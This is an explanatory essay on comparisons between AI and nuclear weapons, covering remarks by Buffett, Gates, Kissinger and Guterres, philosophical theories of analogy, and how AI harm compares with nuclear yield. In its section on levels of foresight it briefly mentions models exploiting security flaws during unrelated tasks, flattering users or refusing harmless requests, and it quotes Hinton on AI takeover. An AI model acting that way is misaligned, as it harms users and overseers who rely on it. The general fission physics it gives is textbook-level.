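# Comparing AI with nuclear weapons, and the claim that AI's makers cannot foresee its outcomes

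## What leaders have said and what the comparison claims

Since 2023 investors, statesmen and technology executives have often compared artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons. The comparison usually serves as an argument: AI resembles nuclear technology in some respects, and so it will, or should, resemble it in another, for instance in how much danger it brings or how strictly governments control it. Such an argument is a nuclear analogy. Many of the same speakers add that even the people who build AI do not know where it is going. (The use of AI inside nuclear command systems, for example to sort warnings of a missile attack, is a different subject.)

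### Warren Buffett's version

Warren Buffett, the American investor who built the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway, made both points in a two-hour special that the business channel CNBC broadcast on 13 January 2026. Even the smartest people in the field "say they don't know where it's going", Buffett remarked, according to Yahoo Finance's *Warren Buffett Compares AI Risks To Those Posed By Nuclear Weapons*. Columbus did not know where he was going either, but Columbus could turn his ships around. With AI, "the genie is out of the bottle". Buffett then turned to the bomb. People once thought that a single country would have it, he said, and after decades of thinking about the problem the world has "eight, going on nine" nuclear powers. (The usual count is already nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.)

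The remark may be older than the broadcast. CNBC's *Warren Buffett* (2026) describes the special as a set of previously unseen interviews, and Krasnova's *If you follow the rules of the game, it's impossible to lose* notes that some of them were recorded after Buffett decided in 2025 to retire.

Buffett had been making the comparison for almost three years by then. Early in 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates showed him ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. At Berkshire's shareholder meeting that May, Buffett called its abilities amazing and said they worried him, because "we won't be able to un-invent it". He said the United States had built the atom bomb for a very good reason, but asked whether that was good for the next 200 years of the world. Mollman (2023), in *Warren Buffett likens unleashing of A.I. to that of atomic bomb*, also reports that Buffett had told a local television station that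 week that ChatGPT could translate the Constitution into Spanish in one second, but could not tell jokes and would not tell him which stocks to buy.

A year later, in May 2024, Buffett told shareholders that the genie was only part of the way out. He said AI was "going to be done by somebody", and that people might wish they had never seen it, or it might do wonderful things. Axios' *Warren Buffett* also reports the one concrete harm he described at that meeting. He had watched a deepfake, a forged video of himself delivering a message he had never given, and he expected this kind of fraud to become "the growth industry of all time". FOX 7 Austin's *Warren Buffett compares AI to nuclear weapons, warns of scamming potential* (2024) quotes him as saying, "I don't know anything about AI."

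Buffett's last long public remarks on the subject came in an interview on 2 May 2026, whose transcript CNBC (2026) released. A deepfake of him had just asked the meeting a question as a joke. He said the worst case would be a really good imitation of a president, at a time when nine or so countries have nuclear weapons, and he said, "We don't know what's going to happen." In the January special he had likened AI to the bomb, but in May he was describing how AI might help set one off.

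Buffett died on 1 December 2026, aged 96. Berkshire Hathaway (2026) announced his death, and Newsweek reported it the same day in *Warren Buffett, billionaire Berkshire Hathaway icon, dead at 96* (Hanson, 2026). He had more standing to speak on nuclear risk than on AI. He had advised the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, since 2002, and NTI credits him with $50 million for a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the grade that power reactors burn. The reserve is in Kazakhstan and is run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. A country that can draw fuel from the reserve has less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for a bomb. Buffett said on television that the only progress since 1945 was from one nuclear power to nine, and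 he had paid for a measure to slow that spread.

### The Einstein quotation

In 2023 and again in the CNBC special, Buffett cited Albert Einstein as saying that the bomb changes everything in the world except how people think. The known text dates from May 1946, about nine months after Hiroshima, though Yahoo Finance and IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett Compares the Risks of the Rapid Rise of AI* both placed the remark in the Second World War. Einstein, then chairman of the new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, telegraphed several hundred prominent Americans to ask for $200,000 for a public education campaign. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 25. maj 1946* reproduces the New York Times report of the telegram, in which Einstein wrote that the release of atomic power had changed everything "save our modes of thinking" and warned of a drift toward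 catastrophe. The Times dated the telegram 24 May, but the New Zealand paper Levin Chronicle's *Drift Towards Catastrophe* (1946) printed the text from a New York dispatch dated 23 May.

The rest of Einstein's telegram matters more than its date. He wrote that the people who had not yet perceived the crisis were those with the power to make great decisions. The scientists "who released this immense power" did perceive it, he wrote, and therefore had an overwhelming responsibility. The quotation supports a complaint that politics adapts slowly to a new weapon. It does not support the idea Buffett set beside it in 2026, that the makers of the bomb did not understand its consequences.

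### Other leaders

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, became known as a theorist of nuclear strategy. In February 2023 he, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher wrote in the Wall Street Journal that AI's own creators are not fully aware of what it can do. Three months later Kissinger told CBS that he was trying to call attention to AI's importance, as he had once done for nuclear weapons. But he thought the new arms race would differ from earlier ones, in which "you could develop plausible theories about how you might prevail". *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers* (Bove, 2023) collects these statements along with two from researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that everyone loses if AI takes over, just as everyone loses a nuclear war, but noted that companies and countries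 can develop AI in secret far more easily than a bomb. Michael Osborne of Oxford wanted an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that even AI's designers had no idea where their breakthrough might lead. He welcomed proposals for a UN body on AI and named the IAEA as one possible model.

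Gates went further than any of them. In September 2026 he told NBC's *Meet the Press* that AI could cause "a billion deaths" and that there had "never been a weapon as powerful" (Scribner, 2026, *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*). He fears that people with bad intentions will use the newest tools for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks AI crossed danger thresholds in both fields early in 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *'The most dangerous thing'*). He also called AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths'*) and dismissed industry self-regulation as "insane" (The Ezra Klein Show, 2026, episode notes for *Bill Gates's Blunt Warning on A.I*).

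Panduro (2026), in *Bill Gates med ny advarsel*, reports that Gates said on the same podcast that AI makes nuclear weapons look like nothing. This wording may be unreliable, because it comes from a Danish translation and the same article says Gates believes the industry *can* regulate itself, the opposite of his position. In October he told Vatican News that AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and also more beneficial than nuclear energy. 冷眸 (2026), in *比尔·盖茨：人工智能可能比核武器更危险，也可能比核能更有益*, says readers must take the two claims together. *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Be a Greater Danger Than Nuclear Weapons* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he repeated the warning about nuclear weapons to CBS News in November.

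Some officials make the comparison enthusiastically. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, calls the effort to build AI "Manhattan Project 2". The comparison's leading opponent is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train most large models.

### How a fission weapon works

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei, releasing energy and two or three neutrons. Each of these neutrons can split another nucleus. Physicists describe the resulting chain by a multiplication factor, k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the chain dies out. A power reactor holds k at 1 to produce heat at a steady rate. A bomb pushes k far above 1 for an instant.

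Suppose k = 2, so each fission causes two more. After n doublings there have been 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 fissions in total. Eighty doublings give about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. Each doubling takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole reaction takes less than a millionth of a second. A kilogram that fissions completely releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, slightly more than the Hiroshima bomb.

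The weapon has to hold enough material together for long enough. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface, and k stays below 1. Designers therefore keep the material in a safe arrangement until firing, when ordinary explosives either shoot one piece of uranium into another or squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough.

For a country that wants a nuclear bomb, getting the material has always been the harder part. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Weapon designers usually want about 90%, which requires an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms in uranium inside a reactor and must then be separated chemically. Both routes need large, unusual installations that inspectors can examine.

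### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its core is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. When training starts, the weights are random and the network outputs gibberish.

Developers then run enormous amounts of text through the network. At each point the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every "token", a word or a piece of one). A training program looks at the word that did come next and computes an error:

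L = −log p(correct word)

A network that gave the correct word a probability of 0.1 has an error of about 2.3. At a probability of 0.5 the error falls to about 0.7. For every weight w, the program works out whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the error, and it moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of words, which takes a lot of computing power, or compute. The network can predict text well only if its weights capture grammar, facts, how arguments usually proceed and the rules of programming languages, though nobody enters any of these by hand.

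In later stages, the developers give the model examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its replies, and set it mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. The program again adjusts the weights to improve these new scores.

Developers choose the training text, the layout of the network and the scoring. They may also write long descriptions of how they want the model to behave, and train it to match them. They do not write the procedure by which the finished model arrives at an answer. That procedure lies in the weights, and researchers can so far read only parts of it. Developers find out much of what a model can do by trying it, as an outsider would. A bomb designer, by contrast, specifies each part for a known physical job. The remark that AI's makers "don't know where it's going" has a real basis in these gaps in developers' understanding,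 but it goes well beyond them.

### What "nuclear" can refer to

Buffett and Gates mostly mean the weapon, which can destroy a city and which a few governments own. Wright means the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first bombs between 1942 and 1945 for about $2 billion. That project would naturally appeal to an energy secretary, because a government gathered scientists and money, moved fast and built the bomb before any other country.

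The arms race is a separate episode with a different lesson. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, each side built more weapons because the other did, and the world's stock passed 60,000 warheads in the 1980s. Kissinger had this in mind when he spoke of theories about how to prevail. A speaker who compares AI with the arms race is describing a competition that rivals force on each other and cannot easily leave, in which the harm need not come from any single system.

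The comparison with power-plant safety is about accidents and involves no enemy. Its example is Chernobyl, where operators and designers who wanted to produce electricity caused a disaster in 1986. The remedy is the usual one for hazardous industries, with licences before operation, tests, and a regulator that can shut a plant down. Gates's call for compulsory monitoring and safety mechanisms in AI models is closer to this comparison than to the one with the bomb, although the bomb is what gets him headlines. The last comparison is with nuclear inspections, which Guterres and Osborne want to copy. These rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check their civilian sites.

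The policy that a nuclear analogy supports depends largely on which of these precedents it uses. Someone who takes the Manhattan Project as the precedent will want to speed AI up, while someone who takes the treaty will want limits on who may build it, and both can truthfully say that AI is "like nuclear".

### The argument in steps

Buffett never laid out his reasoning as a formal argument, and its parts come from different years. Put together, they run as follows:

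1. AI could do vast harm.
2. Nobody can undo AI once it exists.
3. If one developer or country holds back, someone else will build it anyway.
4. The people who make AI cannot foresee its outcome.
5. Nuclear weapons were like this.
6. So AI is dangerous in a similar way.

He claimed from the start that nobody can undo AI, in his 2023 remark about un-inventing. In 2024 he added that someone will build it anyway. In the public record of his remarks, the claim that AI's makers cannot foresee its outcomes appears only in the 2026 special. By then, Kissinger and Guterres had been saying much the same for nearly three years.

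Of the comparison's premises, Buffett gave the least support to the claim that AI could cause vast harm. His examples were fraud and the impersonation of a president, and only the second could conceivably lead to a catastrophe, through the use of existing nuclear weapons. Gates makes a stronger case because he at least names ways AI could cause such harm, through engineered disease and attacks on computer systems.

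The statement that nuclear weapons "were like this" makes several claims, because "this" refers to everything above it in the list. Few people would dispute that nuclear weapons can do vast harm or that the knowledge of how to make them has persisted. The claim that their makers could not foresee the outcomes is much less secure. Buffett thought AI and the bomb had this in common, but Kissinger, who knew far more about nuclear weapons, saw it as a difference between them. He thought strategists could reason about how a nuclear contest might go but could not yet do the same for AI. If Kissinger was right, the makers' lack of foresight may still be a reason to worry about AI, perhaps a stronger one, but the nuclear precedent does not support it.

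"Dangerous in a similar way" is also vague. It might mean that AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war, or that an AI disaster is about as likely as a nuclear one. Buffett's account of the bomb suggests a third reading. He emphasized its spread from one owner to nine, some of whom would scare him even with a pop gun. On this reading, he means that AI will be a permanent danger in the hands of more and more people. This claim is weaker than Gates's claim about a billion deaths and needs less evidence.

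### Five levels of foresight

The claim that "they don't know where it's going" is also too broad. Developers can know a lot about one aspect of a model and little about another, so it helps to separate five levels of foresight.

1. **Basic performance.** Can the developer say, before training a larger model, how low its error in predicting text will be? Developers estimate this with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's training error from its size, its data and its compute.
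2. **Abilities.** Can the developer say what the model will be able to do with that error? An example is whether it will find an unknown security flaw in a web browser. In 2023 Buffett noticed that ChatGPT could translate but could not joke, and nobody could have read that off the error figure.
3. **Behaviour in use.** A model that *can* find security flaws may or may not exploit one when a user gives it an unrelated task. It may flatter its users, or refuse a harmless request. Foresight here means knowing what the model will do with its abilities among real people and real systems.
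4. **The dates of advances.** An example is the year in which AI will first do the work of the best human researchers.
5. **Effects on society.** Examples are whether AI will raise or lower wages over ten years, and whether it will make war between large states more likely. The answers depend on voters, employers and generals as much as on any model.

The leaders who speak of the makers' ignorance are referring to different things. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote about what the systems can do. Guterres spoke of where the breakthrough might lead, which mainly concerns its effects on society. Buffett's "where it's going" could refer to timing or to effects on society. His comparison with Columbus suggests the latter, since Columbus knew his ships well enough but was wrong about the land ahead.

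## How an argument from a historical precedent works

Buffett's remarks about Columbus and about the bomb are both arguments from analogy. Philosophers usually write such an argument in three lines:

1. The source has features A and B.
2. The target has feature A.
3. So the target probably has feature B too.

The source is the case people already know, and the target is the case they want to understand. In Buffett's comparison, nuclear technology is the source and AI is the target. The feature they share (A) is the power to do vast harm and the fact that nobody can un-invent the technology. The feature inferred for AI (B), on the most natural reading of his remarks, is that the danger lasts and spreads to more owners.

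In this kind of argument, unlike in a mathematical proof, true premises do not guarantee a true conclusion. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that other planets had inhabitants because, like the Earth, they go round the sun, get their light from it and turn on their axes, and some have moons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling good arguments of this form from bad ones. But philosophers have worked out some useful questions to ask about them.

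### The reason behind the resemblance

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, sorted the features of a comparison into three groups in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), building on terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of features that source and target are known to share, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of source features that the target is not yet known to have or lack. Hesse's example was the old model of a gas as a collection of tiny billiard balls. Molecules move and collide as billiard balls do, but they have no colour. Many other properties of billiard balls were neutral at first, and physicists could look for new predictions among them.

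For nuclear technology and AI, the positive analogy includes having both civilian and military uses. The negative analogy includes how easily each can be copied, since a thief can copy model weights like any other computer file, while each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. The neutral analogy includes whether rival AI powers will deter each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Any conclusion worth arguing for also belongs to the neutral analogy, because a fact already known about AI would need no support from the nuclear case.

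Hesse also required that, in the source case, the shared features help cause the feature that the speaker wants to carry over. Reid's argument is weak by this standard, because the moon and the Earth's rotation explain little about why the Earth has life, and Reid's list leaves out liquid water.

It is a little too strict to require a known causal link between the properties two things share and the further property we infer. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and noise. Pointed metal attracts electricity in the laboratory, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too. The guess was reasonable, even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one. But Franklin could propose a test, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can test how AI will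 turn out over the next fifty years before deciding what to do about it, so an argument from nuclear history depends more heavily on a reason to expect that the similarities will lead to similar outcomes.

In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha judges an analogy by two tests instead of by overall similarity. There must be a clear connection between A and B in the source case, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case. A difference between the two cases is relevant, and weakens the argument, only if it breaks that connection.

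Bartha's idea is easiest to see in geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area? For a rectangle with sides x and y, the sum x + y is fixed, and

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

The area is therefore largest when x = y. This is a case of a more general fact that if positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are all equal. A box with sides x, y and z has three different faces, with areas xy, yz and zx. The sum of these areas is fixed, and their product is (xyz)², the square of the volume. So the volume is largest when the three areas are equal, which makes the box a cube. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but the general fact holds for three numbers as well as for two.

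A closer resemblance between two cases can even weaken an argument from one to the other. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think Mars could have had simple life. The discovery is better evidence for life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago than for life there now, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica. Mars was warmer then, and cold makes life harder.

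### Ten similarities and ten differences

In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) drew up a table of ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons. On their list, both technologies pose catastrophic risks, have peaceful and violent uses, give great powers an edge, have led to arms races and can cause mutual assured destruction. Both also have military applications, carry a risk of miscalculation, can transform how armies fight, evolve rapidly and can fall into the hands of third parties. In their account, AI differs from nuclear weapons in being general-purpose, lightly regulated, decentralised, often openly available and led by the private sector. Unlike nuclear weapons, it also brings advantages that do not plateau, benefits from other new technologies, can resemble human intelligence, is becoming much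 cheaper and has not yet caused mass deaths.

The tally is ten to ten, but a count like this is a poor basis for any conclusion. It also depends on how finely one divides the list, since "dual use" and "military applications" could be a single row. How much each row matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Two conclusions that speakers often draw from the nuclear case are that AI needs inspectors and that AI could kill millions of people.

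| Row | "AI needs inspectors" | "AI could kill millions" |
|---|---|---|
| Both have peaceful and violent uses | For: a civilian site could hide dangerous work | Little bearing: many dual-use tools cannot kill on this scale |
| Both pose catastrophic risks | For: inspectors would have something to prevent | None: this restates the conclusion |
| Only AI is decentralised | Against: there are more places to inspect | For, if AI can help an attacker: more people could misuse it |
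| Only AI is often openly available | Against: copies run far from any inspected site | For, on the same condition |
| Only AI has not yet caused mass deaths | Little bearing on whether inspection would work | Against, but weakly: before August 1945 the same was true of the bomb |

Nuclear inspectors can do useful work because bomb material comes from a few conspicuous plants, and they can measure it and check it against the records. An argument for AI inspectors has to identify something in AI that serves the same purpose. Klyman and Piliero name a candidate, the advanced chips needed to train a large model. Someone who only counted the rows in their table would miss it, because it appears only in the article's text. They would also miss an important difference, which is that civilian reactors can run without the steps that yield bomb material, whereas no separate "mode" divides peaceful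 AI from harmful AI.

A nuclear bomb can kill so many people because of the chain reaction, and AI has no such mechanism of its own. Anyone who claims that AI could kill millions therefore has to name another way it could happen, such as an engineered disease, and give evidence that AI makes it easier. None of the twenty rows contains such evidence.

Two of the rows, decentralisation and open release, weaken the case for copying nuclear controls because they make inspection harder, but they also make AI more dangerous by putting it within reach of more people who might want to do harm. Subtracting the differences from the similarities would wrongly count them against both conclusions. Klyman and Piliero judge that the differences matter more, but they do not rely on a count. They argue that governments cannot hold back software that dozens of companies build, and note that in 2023 companies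 built 51 notable models and governments built two. This is a serious objection to copying nuclear controls, but it does not show that AI is less dangerous than the bomb, and Klyman and Piliero do not claim that it does.

### How people choose and misuse precedents

In practice people seldom check for a connecting reason. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed this with an invented crisis in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked 42 political science students what the United States should do when a large totalitarian country threatened to attack a small democratic one, with options from appeasement to direct military intervention. Each student read one of two versions, which are described in UC San Diego's lecture slides *Analogical Reasoning*. In the version with hints of the Second World War, the expected attack was called a "blitzkrieg" and refugees were fleeing in boxcars.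 In the version with hints of Vietnam, it was called a "quickstrike" and the refugees were fleeing in small boats across a gulf.

Students who read the Second World War version favoured a tougher response, even though whether refugees travel by rail or by sea has no bearing on whether intervention would succeed. Gilovich found the same effect in experts. When 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players, they gave higher ratings if the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. With groups this small, the experiments show that the effect can occur but are weak evidence of how large it usually is.

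Research on problem-solving suggests that irrelevant details can affect whether people think of a precedent. In an experiment by the psychologists Holyoak and Koh, participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had already read a story in which a similar method repairs the filament of a light bulb. According to UC San Diego, 51% of them solved the tumour problem without a hint when the repair used a laser, which resembles X-rays, but only 26% did when it used ultrasound. After a hint that the story might help, the figures were 68% and 64%. The laser made people more likely to think of the story, but it was hardly more useful than the ultrasound once they had thought of it.

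In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy by the relations two cases share, whether or not the things in them are alike. The Manhattan Project's brilliant physicists, secret laboratory and race against a rival state do not show that AI can be controlled by the same means as nuclear weapons, or that it is dangerous for the same reasons. Those details may well remind people of the project when they read about AI companies.

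Leaders sometimes choose a policy first and look for a precedent afterwards. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* describes how politicians invoke lessons to sell policies that they favour for other reasons. The classic attempt to test whether precedents also influence the choice of policy is *Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong. He studied how President Lyndon Johnson's government decided in 1965 to send large numbers of troops to Vietnam. Using records of private discussions as well as public speeches, he found that officials relied on the same analogies in private, above all the Korean War.

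Those officials compared Vietnam with Korea and saw an aggressor in the north whom American troops could stop. They also saw a risk that China would intervene, as it had in 1950 when American forces pushed deep into North Korea. Khong argues that this combination explains why Johnson intervened and why he chose gradual escalation over harsher options. If politicians had picked the precedent purely for show, it would not explain such a specific choice.

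One senior official, George Ball, went through the differences between Korea and Vietnam. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate and an ally with a stable government, and the war began with an open invasion by about 100,000 troops. In Vietnam the government was weak and the infiltration was slow. These differences were relevant because they affected whether American troops could win, but Ball's colleagues kept to the Korean precedent.

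Experiments with the general public find smaller effects than these stories might suggest. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) gave people one of two lessons about the origins of the Second World War, either that the Allies had been too harsh on Germany at Versailles in 1919 or that they had been too soft on Hitler at Munich in 1938. Participants then read an invented news article that described American policy in the nuclear talks with Iran as either tough or conciliatory. They predicted Iran's behaviour on a scale from −100 to 100, with higher scores for more peaceful behaviour.

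Among 132 students in Belgium, those who had read about Versailles gave Iran an average score of about 8 if American policy was conciliatory and −12 if it was tough. Those who had read about Munich gave similar scores for both policies. When the researchers repeated the study with 392 people in Britain, this difference between the groups disappeared, and scores were about 6 or 7 points higher for conciliatory policy whichever lesson people had read. Across the team's four experiments, the average effect was tiny, at 0.08 of a standard deviation, but it was 0.24 among people who knew relatively little about the current situation. This may matter for AI, because most people who hear AI compared to the bomb know little about how AI works.

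Precedents seem more useful for justifying a decision. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, ran three experiments with 4,444 Americans in which a president faced a foreign policy problem. Approval of the president's strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher when the president cited a historical analogy than in a version without one. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, raised approval about as much.

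### Neustadt and May's remedy

Ernest May, a historian at Harvard, concluded in 1973 that policymakers tend to seize on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits. He and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they presume before comparing it with a precedent. Officials should then list how the precedent is like the present case and how it differs.

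One of Neustadt and May's cases was the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Officials knew that the virus had infected soldiers at one base. It was unclear whether it would spread further, and it was only a presumption that it would kill as many people as in 1918. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and more than 40 million people got the vaccine before the government stopped, but no pandemic came. Russell Alexander, a doctor on the advisory committee, had asked beforehand what new information would change the other members' minds. Neustadt and May recommend that every group of decision-makers ask this question.

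The method could be applied to the proposal that AI needs an agency like the IAEA. It is known that developers train frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips, and that whoever has the weights can run the model. It is unclear how many chips a dangerous model will need in five years. Supporters of the proposal presume that governments would let foreign inspectors into their data centres. A fairly clear answer to Alexander's question is that the argument from nuclear inspection would be much weaker if people could train a dangerous model on a few hundred ordinary chips.

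The method is limited because it does not include a way to choose the precedent. Officials in 1965 could have filled in all the lists for Korea without ever thinking of the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* similarly complains that a few familiar analogies get most of the attention and that few people who cite Munich know it in detail. A 2023 survey by the researcher Matthijs Maas includes 55 less familiar candidates for comparison with AI.

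### How much one case can prove

Even if someone does all this and still thinks nuclear history is a good guide, it is only one case, and a simple calculation shows how little one case can establish.

Let p be the share of very dangerous technologies that the world gets through several decades of without a catastrophe. Someone who knows nothing about p might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. That person then looks at one case, the decades since 1945, in which nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war. The probability of seeing a good outcome is p itself, so by Bayes' rule the new probability density is proportional to p:

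f(p) = 2p

The 2 makes the total probability equal 1. The average of p under this density is

∫₀¹ p · 2p dp = 2/3

The probability that p lies below some value x is x². Cutting off 2.5% at each end gives a 95% interval from √0.025 to √0.975, so after eighty years of nuclear history the share could still be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.99. Ten good outcomes out of ten would give an average of 0.92 and an interval from about 0.72 to almost 1.

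The same arithmetic applies to more pessimistic lessons. Buffett's example is a single technology, nuclear weapons, which spread from one owner to nine. If p is now the share of dangerous technologies that spread this way, the estimate is again 2/3, with the same very wide interval.

Even this estimate is too high, because it assumes that the cases are comparable, so that the same p applies to AI and to nuclear weapons. If there is only an even chance that they are comparable, and the nuclear case is otherwise no evidence about AI, the estimate falls to ½ × ⅔ + ½ × ½, or about 0.58, which is only slightly above the starting value of 0.5. Showing that two cases are comparable requires the kind of connecting reason that Bartha asks for, which arithmetic cannot supply.

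One case can be strong evidence about another if there is good reason to think both work the same way. The Trinity test of July 1945 was a single explosion, but it gave the physicists good reason to expect that a second bomb of the same design would work, because they understood the mechanism and knew that both bombs shared it. Historians have no comparable theory of why the Cold War did not become a full-scale war. Some credit deterrence, others treaties, others luck, and nobody can rerun the period without one of these to see what changes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists this lack of counterfactuals among the known limits of the nuclear precedent, along with the reliance on a single case and possible biases in the historical record.

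People who study the Cold War also belong to a world that survived it. If a nuclear war would have left no historians, any historian looking back would find that no such war had happened, whatever the odds had been. The good outcome would then be no evidence about p, and the estimate would stay at 0.5. A real war would probably have left many survivors, so the correction for this effect is smaller, and philosophers disagree about whether to make it at all.

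Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, found in experiments that telling people how an event turned out made them judge that outcome more likely in retrospect. It also changed which facts they thought had been relevant. This happened even when the reported outcome was false. President John F. Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. His estimate is a reason not to treat the peaceful end of that crisis as proof that nuclear rivals can manage their conflicts.

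### What a comparison can do without close similarity

Hatz knows these objections but thinks critics of the nuclear analogy conclude too much from them. She reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. She found that many of the writers used the comparison to get concepts, find warnings and raise bolder options for discussion, rather than to copy a nuclear policy. None of these uses requires AI to be much like a bomb.

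She makes a good case that the comparison is useful, but we can't tell from her sample how often it misleads. She included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, so authors who considered the comparison and dropped it would mostly be missing. A comparison can also be useful without being evidence, and the three uses differ in how much evidence they provide.

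A concept borrowed from nuclear history can describe a possible situation with AI, but it is not evidence that the situation exists. One proposal in Hatz's review adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side will attack because both would perish. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each state would hold back from seizing a decisive lead in AI because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Whether states are in that situation depends on whether they can find and damage each other's AI systems, and facts about nuclear missiles cannot settle that.

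Warnings can be evidence when they concern people and institutions that the two cases share. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because secrets would leak and rivals would be close behind. The argument depends on people having access to valuable secrets and a rival state wanting them. Both conditions also hold for AI companies, and neither depends on uranium, so this argument passes Bartha's test better than most, though it still rests heavily on one case. The failed Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, supports a similar warning about schemes that rivals see as locking in one country's lead.

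Other warnings only look like lessons from nuclear history. Many of the writers Hatz reviews argue that an "IAEA for AI" would struggle because software is hard to detect and changes quickly. They may be right, but their evidence is about software. The nuclear case led them to the question and gave them a standard for comparison.

In the 1940s, statesmen and scientists seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. This shows that governments can consider giving up a great deal of control over a new technology, which is a reason not to dismiss such ideas as naive. It does not show that AI requires similar measures or that governments would agree to them. They did not agree in the 1940s, even after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

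## Whether AI can do harm on the scale of nuclear weapons

Buffett's first premise, that AI could do vast harm, leaves open how much harm he means, how it would happen and how anyone knows. All of this is fairly well understood for a single nuclear bomb. Some researchers fear that AI could do as much harm as a nuclear war or more, but this would happen through longer chains of events, and so far people have seen only the early steps of any of them.

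### The nuclear yardstick

A bomb's yield, the energy it releases, largely determines how much it destroys. The energy of the blast spreads through a volume, so the distance R at which it can still knock down a house grows with the cube root of the yield Y:

R ∝ Y^(1/3)

The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15,000 tons of TNT and could flatten ordinary houses out to nearly 2 kilometres. A million-ton bomb has about 67 times the yield but does the same damage only about four times as far away, over an area about 16 times as large. The number of deaths also depends on who lives there and what shelter they have. Estimates of deaths at Hiroshima by the end of 1945 range from about 70,000 to 140,000.

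After August 1945, nobody had to argue that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. According to an essay by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the bomb's effect was instant and visible to everyone, while even a very powerful AI might take years to change much. The bomb was also hard to hide. When the Soviet Union secretly tested one in 1949, American and British aircraft caught radioactive particles from it on paper filters. Governments will probably have no comparable instrument for detecting a rival's superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at every kind of thinking, according to the essay.

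The effects of a full nuclear war are much less certain. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight for years, which would ruin harvests. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. That figure comes from computer models and depends on what they assume about how much soot rises and whether countries share food. "The scale of nuclear weapons" can therefore mean anything from a hundred thousand deaths to several billion.

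### The statement of 2023

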